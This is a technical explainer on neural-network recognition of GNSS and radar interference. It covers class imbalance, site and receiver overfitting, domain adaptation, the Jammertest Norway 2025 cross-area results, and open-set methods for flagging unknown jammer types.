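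Retraining only the final layer separates learning features from choosing between classes. The earlier layers turn a spectrogram into a list of features $h(x)$, and the final layer computes a score for each class:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the class's list of weights, one per feature, and $b_k$ is a constant. Developers first train the whole network on the data as it is, then freeze the earlier layers and retrain $w_k$ and $b_k$ on batches that contain every class equally often. Sharma, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts*, explain that this helps because the network learns its features from all the data, and only the boundaries between classes depend on the balanced batches. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) adds that freezing the features lets researchers measure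 the effect of balancing by itself. The final layer can still overfit, however, because the highway network produces 512 features, so retraining would fit 513 numbers for noise jamming from at most nine snapshots.

### Results on the highway recordings

Ott and colleagues compared two ways of training a prototypical network, which averages the features of the labelled examples in each class and assigns a new signal to the nearest average. Each class has one average, however many examples it contains, so class sizes do not directly affect the final comparison. The baseline used cross-entropy, and the alternative added a quadruplet loss, which compares snapshots in groups of four and brings features of the same class closer together while moving those of different classes further apart. The researchers chose the groups from classes that a set of ten networks had trouble separating.

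They averaged the results over ten training runs and reported the F2 score, which combines recall (the detection rate) with precision (the share of reports that are correct) and gives recall more weight. The quadruplet loss raised the score from 0.363 to 0.431. As in the table above, the rare classes improved while a common one got worse. Confusion decreased for a pulsed type of interference with 13 snapshots, noise jamming with 9 and a chirp with 79, but accuracy fell for the low-intensity background class, which has 9,980.

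The improved network had an accuracy of 97.66%, a recall of 0.929 and a precision of 0.151. If the recall and precision are for interference, the network found about 13 in 14 jammed snapshots, but about 17 in 20 of its alarms were false. A recogniser that sorted the three backgrounds perfectly but never reported interference would have had a higher accuracy, 99.87%, even though it would have been less useful.

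Raichur and colleagues taught a network the same 11 classes in five steps, starting with the three background classes and adding two interference classes at a time. Their simplest method, fine-tuning, trained the network only on the new classes at each step. Accuracy fell from 96.06% after the first step to 0.04% after the second, which added the two pulsed classes with 13 and 28 snapshots. The network was evidently giving almost every background snapshot one of the new labels. Forgotten features may explain part of the drop, but Bayes' rule also predicts a drop when the training frequency of the background classes falls to zero. A method that kept examples of earlier classes scored 95.97% after the same step.

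Their own method combines cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which moves features of the same class together and features of different classes apart. After all five steps, adding the contrastive loss had raised accuracy from 94.26% to 96.18% and the F1 score, which weights recall and precision equally, from 0.551 to 0.601. A competing method called FOSTER had an accuracy of 93.53%, less than three percentage points below the best of these results, but its F1 score was a third lower, at 0.401.

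Both studies changed how the network learns features, so neither isolates the effect of class weights or logit adjustment. Their results support the general trade-off between rare and common classes, but they do not show which method in the table would work best on real highway recordings.

### When the skew is harmless

Requiring strong evidence for a rare class is correct if each class is as common in use as in training and all errors are equally serious. In the bell-curve example, the uncorrected recogniser makes about seven errors on the highway counts, and the fully balanced one makes about 4,500.

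Unequal costs change the best threshold. If $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of missing the rare class and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a false alarm, the recogniser should report the rare class when

$$\frac{p(x \mid r)}{p(x \mid c)} > \frac{\pi_c}{\pi_r}\times\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed threat is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the required factor falls from 22,000 to 22, close to what the effective-number weight gives with β = 0.9999. Full balancing is optimal only if one miss is as bad as 22,000 false alarms, although it is often presented as the neutral choice. A toll operator who has to stop a truck after every alarm would be unlikely to accept that ratio. An aircrew might accept a high ratio for a missile radar, though frequent false warnings could lead the crew to ignore the display.

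Some designs let developers set how much each kind of error counts. *Intelligent Radar Jamming Recognition in Open Set Environment* (2022) sets the threshold for labelling a signal "unknown" by minimising a weighted count of errors. One weight applies to known jamming that the recogniser labels unknown, and the other to unknown jamming that it labels known. A developer who worries more about new threats can raise the second weight.

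The best threshold also moves when frequencies change. Suppose that noise jamming rises to one signal in 100. The best factor is now 99, but the trained recogniser still demands 22,000. In the bell-curve example it continues to detect 31% of the jammed signals, when a recogniser with the right priors would detect 80%. If developers know the new frequencies, they can correct the scores without retraining:

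$$z_k - \log\pi_k^{\text{train}} + \log\pi_k^{\text{use}}$$

They seldom know them in advance, and an adversary can change them suddenly. Even the ratio of 22,000 may be unreliable, because the highway researchers probably supplied the jammers themselves.

*Revisiting Long-tailed Image Classification* (2023) tested photograph recognisers on data that was more or less imbalanced than their training data and found that the methods ranked in a similar order. A developer can therefore have some confidence that a well-chosen method will still compare well when the degree of imbalance changes. However, the ranking can stay the same even if every method gets worse, and most methods still had low accuracy on their worst class under severe imbalance.

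### The limits of nine recordings

All these remedies reuse existing examples. Giving a noise-jamming snapshot a weight of 22,000 has the same effect on the average loss as copying it 22,000 times, and neither adds a new bandwidth, distance or background. Only about six of the nine snapshots are in the training set, so if one of them is mislabelled, about a sixth of the class's weight goes to a wrong label.

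Small samples also leave out part of a class's natural variety. If a variant makes up a tenth of all noise jamming, nine independent recordings have a $0.9^9$, or 39%, chance of missing it. Recordings of the same device from the same bridge are hardly independent, so the real coverage is probably worse. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in use as in training. A handful of examples is weak evidence that this assumption holds.

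Sharma and colleagues found scarcity less damaging than this suggests. They divided 1,000 classes of photographs into three groups by number of images and trained a separate network for each group, starting from a network trained on all the data. When they told the system which group each test image belonged to, accuracy on the rare classes rose to the level of the common ones. They concluded that competition from common classes was a bigger problem than the shortage of rare examples, since the rare classes could reuse features learned from the common ones. But knowing the group also rules out most of the wrong answers, because an image from the rarest group has 136 possible classes instead of 1,000. The photograph collection also had 391 classes with at least 100 images each, which provided many features for the rare classes to reuse. The common classes in the highway data contain no interference,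 so a network can learn little about jammers from them, though it can learn much about the background.

More data may help more than a better loss function. In the study by Ott and colleagues, a network with an extra convolutional layer had an F2 score of 0.281 before further training and 0.520 after training on additional data, compared with 0.431 for the quadruplet loss. Few-shot learning, in which a trained network learns a new class from a few examples, still needs those examples. For a signal type with no recordings, the effective number $E_n$ is zero, so the weight $1/E_n$ is undefined, and a closed-set recogniser has no score for that type that could be adjusted.

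## How overfitting ties a recogniser to its training signals, receivers and sites

A recogniser overfits when it learns details of its training data that do not hold for other signals. One form is memorisation, in which a large network stores individual recordings, including their random noise, with their labels. The other is shortcut learning, in which the network relies on a feature that accompanies a label throughout the training set but not outside it. If every chirp in a collection came from the same signal generator, a slight distortion in its output would identify chirps as reliably as their changing frequency.

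Validation data exposes memorisation much better than it exposes shortcuts. The extra error at a new site is the sum of two gaps:

$$E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}} = (E_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{train}}) + (E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{val}})$$

Memorising noise widens the gap between training and validation error, because the noise in one recording does not recur in another. A shortcut that relies on the receiver or site can leave that gap close to zero, because the validation recordings usually share both with the training recordings. If a recogniser's error rate is 1% in training, 2% in validation and 40% at a new site, the gap between training and validation accounts for only one percentage point of the 39-point increase.

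To guard against overfitting, many developers stop training when validation error begins to rise. This limits memorisation, but if a shortcut also works on the validation data, validation error keeps falling while the network learns it. Gaikwad, Heublein and colleagues (2024) use a different stopping rule in *Federated Learning with MMD-based Early Stopping for Adaptive GNSS Interference Classification*. In their system, each roadside station trains its own copy of a network and sends only the weights to a central server. They warn that with uneven classes and a fixed number of passes through the data, a station's network may overfit some labels and underfit others. They therefore vary the number of passes, up to five per round, according to how far the station's features lie from those of the central network.

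### What a network can learn instead of the waveform

A receiver never records the transmitted waveform alone. A simple model of the recorded signal is

$$y(t) = g\,(h * x)(t) + n(t)$$

where $x$ is the transmitted signal, $h$ describes the path it took, $*$ stands for the blending of its delayed copies, $g$ is the receiver's gain and $n$ is noise. The label depends on $x$, but the network receives only $y$, so any regularity in the other three terms can become a shortcut.

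A recogniser can overfit to the gain of the receiver it was trained on. Soner, Aksoy and Halaçlı (2026), in *Real-time Pre-Correlation GNSS Interference Classification with Lightweight Learned Algorithms*, observe that wideband noise jamming looks the same as an empty band with a higher noise floor. On one receiver, total energy easily separates the two. On a receiver with more gain, however, an empty band could have as much energy as jamming had on the first, and the recogniser could mistake it for jamming.

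The length of the recording also changes what a waveform looks like. The first German highway station stores 20 milliseconds at a time, but one antenna in the Fraunhofer test hall stores 10 microseconds, a two-thousandth as much. In *The S-ICDF Dataset*, Wielenberg, Heublein and colleagues (2026) simulated similarly short recordings of interference in an industrial hall. Their slowest chirps take 2.5 milliseconds per sweep. If such a chirp covers 20 megahertz, its frequency moves by only 0.08 megahertz during one recording. That is too little for such a short recording to resolve, so the chirp looks almost like a single tone. Their network did confuse medium chirps with slow ones, and chirps whose frequency changes along a straight line with those that follow a curve.

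Distance and movement also affect the recorded signal. On the second highway, Heublein and colleagues found that interference grew stronger as the car approached a station, and that snapshots recorded at 100 kilometres an hour were distinguishable from those recorded at 180. In the Seetal Alps in Austria, they drove a jammer past two low-cost sensors and predicted its direction of travel with 87% accuracy. This information helps to find a jammer, but a network can also learn to associate a jamming type with the way one test car drove past.

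Multipath, the arrival of reflected copies alongside the direct signal, stamps the site onto the spectrum. With one reflection of relative strength $a$ and delay $\tau$, the gain at frequency $f$ is

$$|H(f)| = \left|1 + a\,e^{-j2\pi f\tau}\right|$$

If the reflection has half the amplitude of the direct signal, the gain varies between 0.5 and 1.5, a difference of 9.5 decibels in power. A reflected path 30 metres longer than the direct one produces a peak every 10 megahertz, so flat noise appears striped. At the main GPS frequency, changing the path difference by about 10 centimetres turns a peak into a trough. In the test hall, the researchers placed absorber walls between transmitter and receiver to create different multipath conditions. A network trained to identify the condition from the recordings was right 81% of the time, so the recordings evidently contain much information about the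 room.

Radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual devices by small imperfections in their hardware, is especially vulnerable to this kind of overfitting. If one radio always transmits from the left of a room and another from the right, a network can tell them apart by how their signals reflect around the room, without learning anything about their hardware. Accuracy can then fall sharply when the radios swap positions. White and colleagues' high score for 12 radios comes from a single session, so this weakness could have inflated it. Their repeat recordings allow a stricter test, but a complete test would also vary the radios' positions.

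Simulators also add regularities to the data. Every pulsed signal in Wielenberg and colleagues' dataset is on for exactly half the time. To study individual settings, they changed one at a time and kept the others at default values. This makes the effect of each setting easy to measure, but it covers only 23 of the 63 possible combinations of 21 noise levels and three limits on the number of reflections. A network trained on such data would have no examples that combine strong noise with few reflections, although it would have examples of each.

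### Training on one site and testing on another

Heublein and colleagues from the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured these effects with six sets of snapshots, two from German highways and four from indoor sites. They mapped all the labels to a common list of "no interference" and eight interference classes. They then trained ResNet18 on data from one setting and tested it on the others, repeating each training run ten times from different random starting points.

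Accuracy was 99.9% within the highway datasets and lower within the large indoor datasets. The researchers attribute the lower indoor accuracy to multipath. Accuracy fell substantially whenever the test data came from a different dataset, and they describe training indoors and testing on the highways as ineffective. Training on all the datasets together gave about 91%, much better than the transfer between individual datasets. However, all six test sites had also contributed training data, so this result does not predict accuracy at a new site.

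Class frequencies complicate these comparisons. A recogniser that always output "no interference" would score 93.8% on the second highway's test set, so one trained on the first highway could seem to transfer well without recognising any jammers there. In the indoor hall, only 16% of the training snapshots from the low-frequency antenna are free of interference, so by Bayes' rule a network trained on them needs less evidence to report a jammer. This bias may cause some of its errors on the highway, and unfamiliar receivers and surroundings may cause others. Developers can correct only the errors caused by the bias by adjusting the network's scores.

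The team also compared 20 network designs, testing each within the individual datasets and on the combined data. Most did well on the highways and worse indoors, and many lost accuracy on the combined data. Two designs, gMLP and TSiT, did consistently well, and gMLP had an F2 score of 0.95 on the first highway. Several recurrent networks, which process a recording step by step in time, tended to overfit. The researchers explain that the order of events matters less in these snapshots than the frequencies present. Small networks did much worse than larger ones such as the team's ResNet, which has 11.2 million parameters. Larger networks can memorise more easily, so this suggests that memorisation was not the main obstacle.

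In another experiment, they randomly flipped, zoomed, brightened or added noise to the training images. Accuracy within each dataset stayed the same, but accuracy across datasets improved markedly, especially on the first highway. Tests using only data from the training site would have missed this improvement.

### Outlier detection, domain adaptation and pseudo-labelling

The team next used low-cost sensors that, once per second, take a set of measurements including signal power across the band and the number of visible satellites. Each set is labelled only as interference or no interference. The researchers first tried 29 outlier detectors, algorithms that flag unusual measurements. Five detectors had accuracies of up to 100% on the first highway, but accuracy in the Seetal Alps was between 50% and 70%. In a small laboratory, some detectors gave the same answer for every measurement.

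The best settings also depended on the site. Isolation Forest, one of the detectors, uses random decision trees to separate unusual measurements from the rest. Using more than 100 trees reduced its accuracy on the highway, but adding trees improved it in the Alps. Developers can therefore overfit a detector to a site through their choice of settings, even if they train it without labels.

Domain adaptation tries to make a network's features look alike at two sites. The network trains on labelled recordings from a source site and unlabelled recordings from a target site, with a combined loss:

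$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, d(\text{source features}, \text{target features})$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classification loss on the source recordings, $d$ measures the difference between the two sets of features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A simple choice of $d$, which Gaikwad and colleagues use to compare their station and central networks, is the squared distance between the average features:

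$$d = \left\|\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s} f(x_i^s) - \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t} f(x_j^t)\right\|^2$$

This is the linear form of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Deep CORAL instead compares how the features vary together, and HoMM compares finer details of their distributions. DANN trains a second network to predict which site a recording came from, and adjusts the features to make that prediction difficult.

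The team tested 24 methods with the first highway as the target. With the large hall as the source, the best methods were DANN, Deep CORAL, HoMM and DAN (which is based on MMD), with accuracies of up to 90%. With the Seetal Alps as the source, the best methods reached up to 80% and included Deep CORAL, DDC (also based on MMD), the linear and kernel forms of MMD, and a combination of MMD with CORAL. Only Deep CORAL was among the best with both sources.

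These results come from a yes-or-no task on low-cost sensors, so they don't show that adaptation would help a recogniser name jamming types from spectrograms. Matching average features across sites can also be harmful when the sites have different class frequencies. Suppose a feature is 1 for jamming and 0 otherwise at both sites. If half the hall recordings contain jamming but only one in 1,000 highway recordings does, the averages are 0.5 and 0.001. The loss then pushes these averages together, even though the feature already means the same thing at both sites. CoDATS, one of the 24 methods, can reduce this problem if the target site's class frequencies are known.

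Choosing between the methods is similarly difficult because the target recordings have no labels for comparing the methods' results. The researchers therefore considered using a few labelled target examples to choose, which takes less work than labelling a full validation set. However, even a few labelled examples of jamming may take a long time to collect at a highway where jammers are rare.

Pseudo-labelling, the voting method described earlier, also worked better indoors than on the highway. In the hall, when all four networks agreed on a label, it was correct 99.98% of the time. Increasing the share of hand-labelled data from 10% to 50% raised final accuracy only slightly. On the first highway, networks that started with 10% of the labels mostly predicted "no interference". With 70%, results varied between runs, and in some runs the networks never predicted interference. The team concludes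 that pseudo-labelling can save about 30% of the labels, but the highway results suggest that this saving may not apply to rare jammers.

As an alternative, the researchers tried virtual adversarial training, which penalises a network if a tiny change to a recording changes its answer. They tested it on new multipath scenarios in the hall, with between 10% and 50% of the data labelled. When the training and test sets contained the same interference types, the method raised accuracy at four of the five labelling levels. With half the data labelled, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 82.7%. When the types differed, the method reduced accuracy at four of the five levels, with a fall from 75.1% to 71.6% when half the data was labelled.

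### Jammertest Norway 2025

At Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, the authorities permit outdoor jamming and publish a schedule of the transmissions. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues recorded the event in two test areas, using a single-antenna receiver and a four-element antenna array in both (*Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, 2026). The recordings include jamming, spoofing (transmitting fake satellite signals) and meaconing (rebroadcasting real ones).

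The team compared 17 network designs on data from both areas, and several identified about 98% or more of the signals. The results were very different when the networks were trained in one area and tested in the other. The table shows accuracy in one frequency band, including for weak jammers.

| Receiver | Training area | Accuracy in Area 1 | Accuracy in Area 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single antenna | Area 1 | 99.56% | 37.19% |
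| Single antenna | Area 2 | 14.65% | 97.08% |
| Single antenna | Both | 99.48% | 97.08% |
| Array | Area 1 | 99.53% | 17.01% |
| Array | Area 2 | 3.55% | 99.21% |

A second version of the network also estimated each signal's bandwidth and strength. With the single antenna and training in Area 1, its typical errors there were 0.29 megahertz and 1.2 decibels. In Area 2 they rose to 15 megahertz and 17.7 decibels. These estimates don't require a label for the signal, so missing labels alone don't explain the network's poorer results in Area 2.

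The equipment used to make the training recordings also affected accuracy. Heublein and colleagues trained networks on indoor recordings made with the same family of single-antenna receivers but three different amplifier setups, then tested them on the Norwegian data. The three setups gave accuracies of 53.8%, 83.2% and 57.4%. Training on recordings from an open field gave 79.1%. Training on Wielenberg and colleagues' simulated signals gave 37.8%, although a network tested within that simulation had identified 99.89% of the signal classes.

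### Changed surroundings or a new signal

The drop between the Norwegian areas may reflect differences in the signals as well as the surroundings. The schedule for Area 1 contains no signals labelled as chirps or triangular sweeps, while Area 2 has many of both. A closed-set recogniser trained in Area 1 could not classify these signals correctly, however well it worked in the new surroundings.

The array's published confusion matrices make it possible to estimate how much each cause contributed. Of 2,663 test signals in Area 2, 1,798 belong to the chirp and triangular classes that Area 1 lacks. Only 865, or a share $s$ of 32.5%, belong to classes that occur in both areas. Accuracy on the new classes must be zero, so overall accuracy is

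$$A = s \times A_{\text{known}}$$

If the network had recognised the known classes as well as it did in Area 1, it would have scored about 32%. It actually scored 17%, which corresponds to about 52% on the known classes. The new classes account for about 67 of the 82.5 percentage points lost, and worse recognition of the known classes accounts for about 15.

Both effects are serious, since the network misidentified nearly half the signals from classes it had labels for. The surroundings may not explain all those errors, because the signals themselves also differed. For example, Area 2 includes noise-like jamming with a bandwidth of 2 megahertz, while the corresponding signals in Area 1 had bandwidths of 10 or 20 megahertz. Some errors on the new classes may also be partly a matter of naming, because the Area 1 labels include "sweep", which describes a chirp quite well. Other errors were clearly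 mistakes, such as the network labelling 306 of 325 triangular signals as spoofing in a test without weak jammers.

When a recogniser fails on a known signal because the surroundings are new, recordings from the new site or domain adaptation can help. When the signal itself is new, the recogniser needs a new label for it or the option to answer "unknown". Domain adaptation could make a new signal harder to notice, because it pulls the target site's features towards the source site's and may place the new signal among familiar ones.

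If all the known signals in a test come from one site and all the unknown ones from another, an open-set recogniser can score well by detecting the change of site rather than the new signals. It might label a known chirp "unknown" at the second site and miss a new jammer at the first. To tell the two abilities apart, researchers need to include known signals from the second site and unknown signals from the first.

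## What happens to a signal type that was never in the training set

A closed-set recogniser assigns every signal to a known type, so it misidentifies every signal of an unknown type, often with high confidence. Open-set methods can reject signals that fit no known type. They detect many unknown signals this way, but they also reject some known ones.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose a recogniser knows three jamming types: single-tone, chirp and pulsed. It receives a signal of a fourth type and computes scores of 6, 1 and 0. Softmax turns the first score into a confidence of

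$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6}+e^{1}+e^{0}} = \frac{403.4}{407.1} \approx 0.991$$

The recogniser reports single-tone jamming with 99% confidence. The other two confidences are 0.007 and 0.002. The three must add up to one because each is a fraction whose denominator is the sum of all three numerators.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −2, −7 and −8 would give exactly the same confidences, even though every score is eight points lower. If the winning score leads each of the others by $g$, the top confidence among $K$ types is

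$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-g}}$$

With three types, a lead of 5.3 is enough for 99% confidence. The signal only has to resemble single-tone jamming clearly more than it resembles the other two types, even if the resemblance isn't close.

Shebert, Martone and Buehrer (2021), in *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that softmax is unsuitable for this task because it assumes that the known types cover every possibility. A developer could reject all signals with a softmax confidence below 0.9, but this would miss any new signal that the recogniser assigns to a known type with high confidence, such as the one in the example.

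### Open-space risk

A closed-set recogniser also assigns known labels to signals with feature values that never occurred in training. Suppose it uses a single feature, which lies between 0 and 2 for the training tones and between 4 and 6 for the training chirps. If training puts the boundary at 3, the recogniser labels every signal above 3 a chirp, including one with a value of 90.

Open space is the part of the feature space that lies far from any training data, and open-space risk is the risk of giving known labels there. For a class whose label covers a region $A$, a simple measure is the share of that region that lies in the open space $O$:

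$$R = \frac{\text{volume}(A \cap O)}{\text{volume}(A)}$$

If the feature can range from 0 to 100, the chirp region is 97 units long and the training examples cover only 2 of them. Counting the other 95 as open space gives a risk of 95/97, or 98%. Limiting the chirp label to values between 3.5 and 6.5 reduces the risk to 1/3, or 33%. *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (Shebert, Kirk and Buehrer, 2023) similarly describes the aim of open-set methods as drawing tighter boundaries around the known types, so that unknown signals fall outside all of them. If the boundaries are too tight, unusual examples of known types also fall outside.

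Setting tight boundaries is harder when there are many features. If a ball's radius is 10% too large, its area is 21% too large in two dimensions, but its volume is about 40 billion times too large in 256 dimensions. The latter figure exaggerates the practical danger, because real signals occupy only a small part of the feature space. But developers don't know in advance which part a new type will occupy.

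### Four ways to answer "unknown"

The simplest method is a threshold on the network's scores. Shebert and colleagues replaced softmax with the sigmoid function, which converts each score separately:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Sigmoid outputs need not add up to one, so they can all be low. Scores of −2, −7 and −8 become 0.12, 0.001 and 0.0003, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject the signal. Scores of 6, 1 and 0 become 0.998, 0.73 and 0.5, so only a much stricter threshold would reject it. A sigmoid threshold rejects unknown signals only if they produce low scores, and training on known types alone cannot guarantee that they will.

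OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult developed for image recognition, estimates how unusual a signal would be as a member of each class. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, adapted it to identify drones by their radio signals. For each known class, OpenMax takes the training examples that the network classified correctly and averages their lists of scores. It then measures how far each example lies from this average and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, uses this distribution to model unusually large or small values. The fitted curve gives a value between 0 and 1 for a new signal at distance $d$ from the average:

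$$F(d) = 1-\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\lambda}\right)^{\kappa}\right], \qquad d>\tau$$

Here $\tau$ sets where the curve begins, $\lambda$ its width and $\kappa$ its shape. With $\tau = 8$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$, the curve gives 0.22 at a distance of 8.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 10. OpenMax reduces the scores of the leading classes according to these values and adds up the reductions to get the score for "unknown". In the three-type example, suppose it reduces only the leading score of 6. At a distance of 10, nearly all of that score moves to "unknown", giving it a confidence of 99%. At 8.5, single-tone jamming still has the highest confidence, at 93%.

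OpenMax needs no fixed confidence threshold, but developers must still choose how many of the largest distances to include in the fit. Gao and colleagues chose this number using validation data because it affects the balance between accuracy on known types and accuracy on unknown types.

A recogniser can also measure a signal's distance from the centre of each class directly. Ordinary distance treats all features alike, whereas the Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. In its simplest form, which treats the features as uncorrelated, the distance from features $z$ to the centre $c_k$ of class $k$ is

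$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{(z_j-c_{kj})^2}{\sigma_{kj}^2}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\sigma_{kj}$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ within the class. A deviation of 1 counts as 10 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.1, but only as 0.5 if it is 2. The recogniser labels the signal "unknown" if it lies too far from every centre. A single centre describes a compact class well, but it can fail for a class with two separate variants, because the average may lie in the empty space between them.

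Reconstruction error doesn't rely on class scores at all. An autoencoder is a network with two halves: an encoder $E$ that compresses a signal into a short list of features, and a decoder $D$ that tries to restore the original. Developers train it on known types, on the assumption that it will restore unfamiliar signals less accurately. The recogniser then rejects signals with a large error,

$$e(x) = \lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

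An autoencoder can easily restore some unknown signals, such as a steady tone, because they are simple. Noise is hard to restore even when it is familiar, because it has little structure to compress. If the autoencoder restores the jamming perfectly and none of the background noise, the error is 9% of the recording's power at a jamming-to-noise ratio (JNR) of 10 decibels and 50% at 0 decibels. A threshold that works for strong signals could therefore reject every weak one.

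### The 2021 wireless-standard test

In 2021, Shebert and colleagues measured the drawbacks of rejecting signals as unknown. They trained a network on seven known types of simulated signal: 4G and 5G transmissions in both directions, Wi-Fi 6, Bluetooth Low Energy, and a narrowband standard for connected devices. They used AM, FM and three generic digital waveforms as the unknown types. The generic waveforms resemble those in the known standards but lack their synchronisation and control signals. Each example lasted about a millisecond and included fading, frequency errors and noise.

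At signal-to-noise ratios above 0 decibels, the closed-set version identified 94.5% of the known signals and, by design, none of the unknown ones. With a sigmoid threshold of 0.9999 (a score of about 9.2), the open-set version identified 86% of the known signals and detected 95.5% of the unknown ones.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often unknown types appear. If a share $u$ of all signals is unknown, the two versions give equal numbers of correct answers when

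$$94.5(1-u) = 86(1-u)+95.5u$$

This gives a share of about 8%. Below that, the closed-set version is better if all errors are equally serious. The 95.5% figure may also be optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using results for the same five unknown types.

Most of the rejected known signals were 4G and 5G transmissions, which the closed-set version had also tended to confuse with each other. AM and FM, the only analogue signals in the experiment, were the easiest unknown types to detect, with every signal rejected at 10 decibels.

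### RCAE-OWR and the grouping of unknown jammers

Rejecting unknown signals still leaves an analyst with recordings to identify. *Radar Active Jamming Recognition under Open World Setting*, by Zhang, Zhao and Bu, introduces RCAE-OWR (short for "residual convolutional autoencoder" and "open world recognition"), which also sorts these recordings into groups.

The encoder takes 512 IQ samples and passes them through convolutional layers, which look for short patterns. Shortcut connections between layers make the network easier to train. A decoder restores the signal from the encoder's features, while a classifier uses the same features to name the jamming type. Training minimises a joint loss over batches of $M$ examples:

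$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \frac{0.02}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert E(x_i)-c_{y_i}\rVert^2 + \frac{10}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert D(E(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which separates the known types. The middle term, the centre loss, pulls each example towards the centre $c_{y_i}$ of its class. The last term is the reconstruction error, which RCAE-OWR uses only in training, not to reject signals. It trains the encoder to keep information that isn't needed to separate the known types but may help to distinguish a new one.

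All three terms improved the results. The complete method was correct for 99.5% of signals, compared with 98.2% without the centre loss, 96.2% without the reconstruction error and 95.1% without cross-entropy.

After training, the researchers freeze the encoder and compute a centre for each known type. When a signal arrives, the method measures its Mahalanobis distance to every centre and compares the smallest distance with the threshold

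$$\Theta = 3\lambda\sqrt{m}$$

A signal whose $m$ features all lay three standard deviations from a centre would be at a distance of $3\sqrt{m}$. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the method accepts a signal if its features deviate by no more than about 1.5 standard deviations on average. Raising $\lambda$ accepts more signals of both kinds, and the best balance in their tests was between about 0.5 and 0.7.

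The first rejected signal starts a group called U1. For each later rejected signal, the method finds the nearest unknown group and compares the distance with a second threshold, which depends on the signal's distances from the existing centres. The signal then joins that group or starts another. The method works without being given the number of new types, but an analyst still has to work out what each group contains. The groups may depend on the order in which signals arrive, because the earliest ones set the first centres.

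The researchers trained the method only on strong examples of the known jamming types, then tested it on their nine simulated types of radar jamming. With seven types known and two unknown, it recognised more than 92% of signals at jamming-to-noise ratios above 10 decibels. At 10 decibels, accuracy on the seven known types averaged 95.0%, compared with 96.7% for a closed-set version of the same encoder. Accuracy fell most for frequency-hopping jamming, from 95% to 90.5%.

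This drawback is much smaller than in the wireless-standard test, but the two experiments used different signals and noise levels, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Other pairs of unknown types gave similar results. In three such tests at JNRs of 12 decibels or more, the method detected at least 99.5% of unknown signals and accepted 96.6% to 99.4% of known ones.

### Openness and the number of unknown types

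Openness describes how many of the types in a test were missing from training. Zhang, Zhao and Bu define it as

$$\text{openness} = 1-\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of types in the training and test sets. A closed-set test has an openness of 0. With five of the nine jamming types in training, the openness is $1-\sqrt{5/9}$, or 0.25. At that level, the average F1 score of RCAE-OWR was 4.3% higher than that of another neural-network method and 10.3% higher than that of a method with hand-picked features.

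The table gives the average F1 score for grouping the unknown types at a JNR of 12 decibels.

| Known types | Unknown types | Openness | Average F1 on unknown types |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.956 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.922 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.886 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.712 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.511 |

The score falls by 0.174 when the number of unknown types rises from four to five. The published F1 for one of the five types, 0.692, repeats the value of its recall, but its precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.61. With that correction, the true drop is probably nearer 0.19.

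Because the total is always nine, each added unknown type replaces a known one. The method then has more groups to separate and fewer types to learn useful features from, and the experiment cannot show which change reduces performance more. A better test would add unknown types while keeping the known ones fixed, then vary the number of known types while keeping the unknown ones fixed.

Openness also depends on the number of types but not on how similar they are. An unknown type that closely resembles a known one raises openness as much as one unlike anything in the training set, although the similar type is much harder to detect.

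### Looking for features that reveal new signals

Several newer designs try to improve the features before deciding what to reject. Wei, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Time-Frequency Representations for Unknown Waveform Detection*, start from the observation that a new signal may resemble a known one in its waveform or its spectrum, but is less likely to resemble it in both. Their system has two networks, one for the samples over time and one for their frequencies. During training, an extra loss penalises similarity between the two sets of features:

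$$L_{\cos} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{z_k^{\text{time}}\cdot z_k^{\text{freq}}}{\lVert z_k^{\text{time}}\rVert\,\lVert z_k^{\text{freq}}\rVert}$$

Without this loss, both networks might learn similar features, and they would then probably mistake the same new signals for known ones. If each network made this mistake on 20% of unknown signals and their mistakes were independent, both would make it on only 4%. Making the features less similar makes independent mistakes more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

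The system averages the scores from the two networks and rejects a signal if the highest average is below a threshold. Wei and colleagues trained it on simulated Wi-Fi, Bluetooth Low Energy and LTE (4G) signals at SNRs from −10 to 25 decibels. They used Zigbee, a short-range wireless standard, to set the threshold, and kept an older form of Wi-Fi for the final test. The result is more convincing because they didn't set the threshold on the signal type used in the test, but the test contains only one new type.

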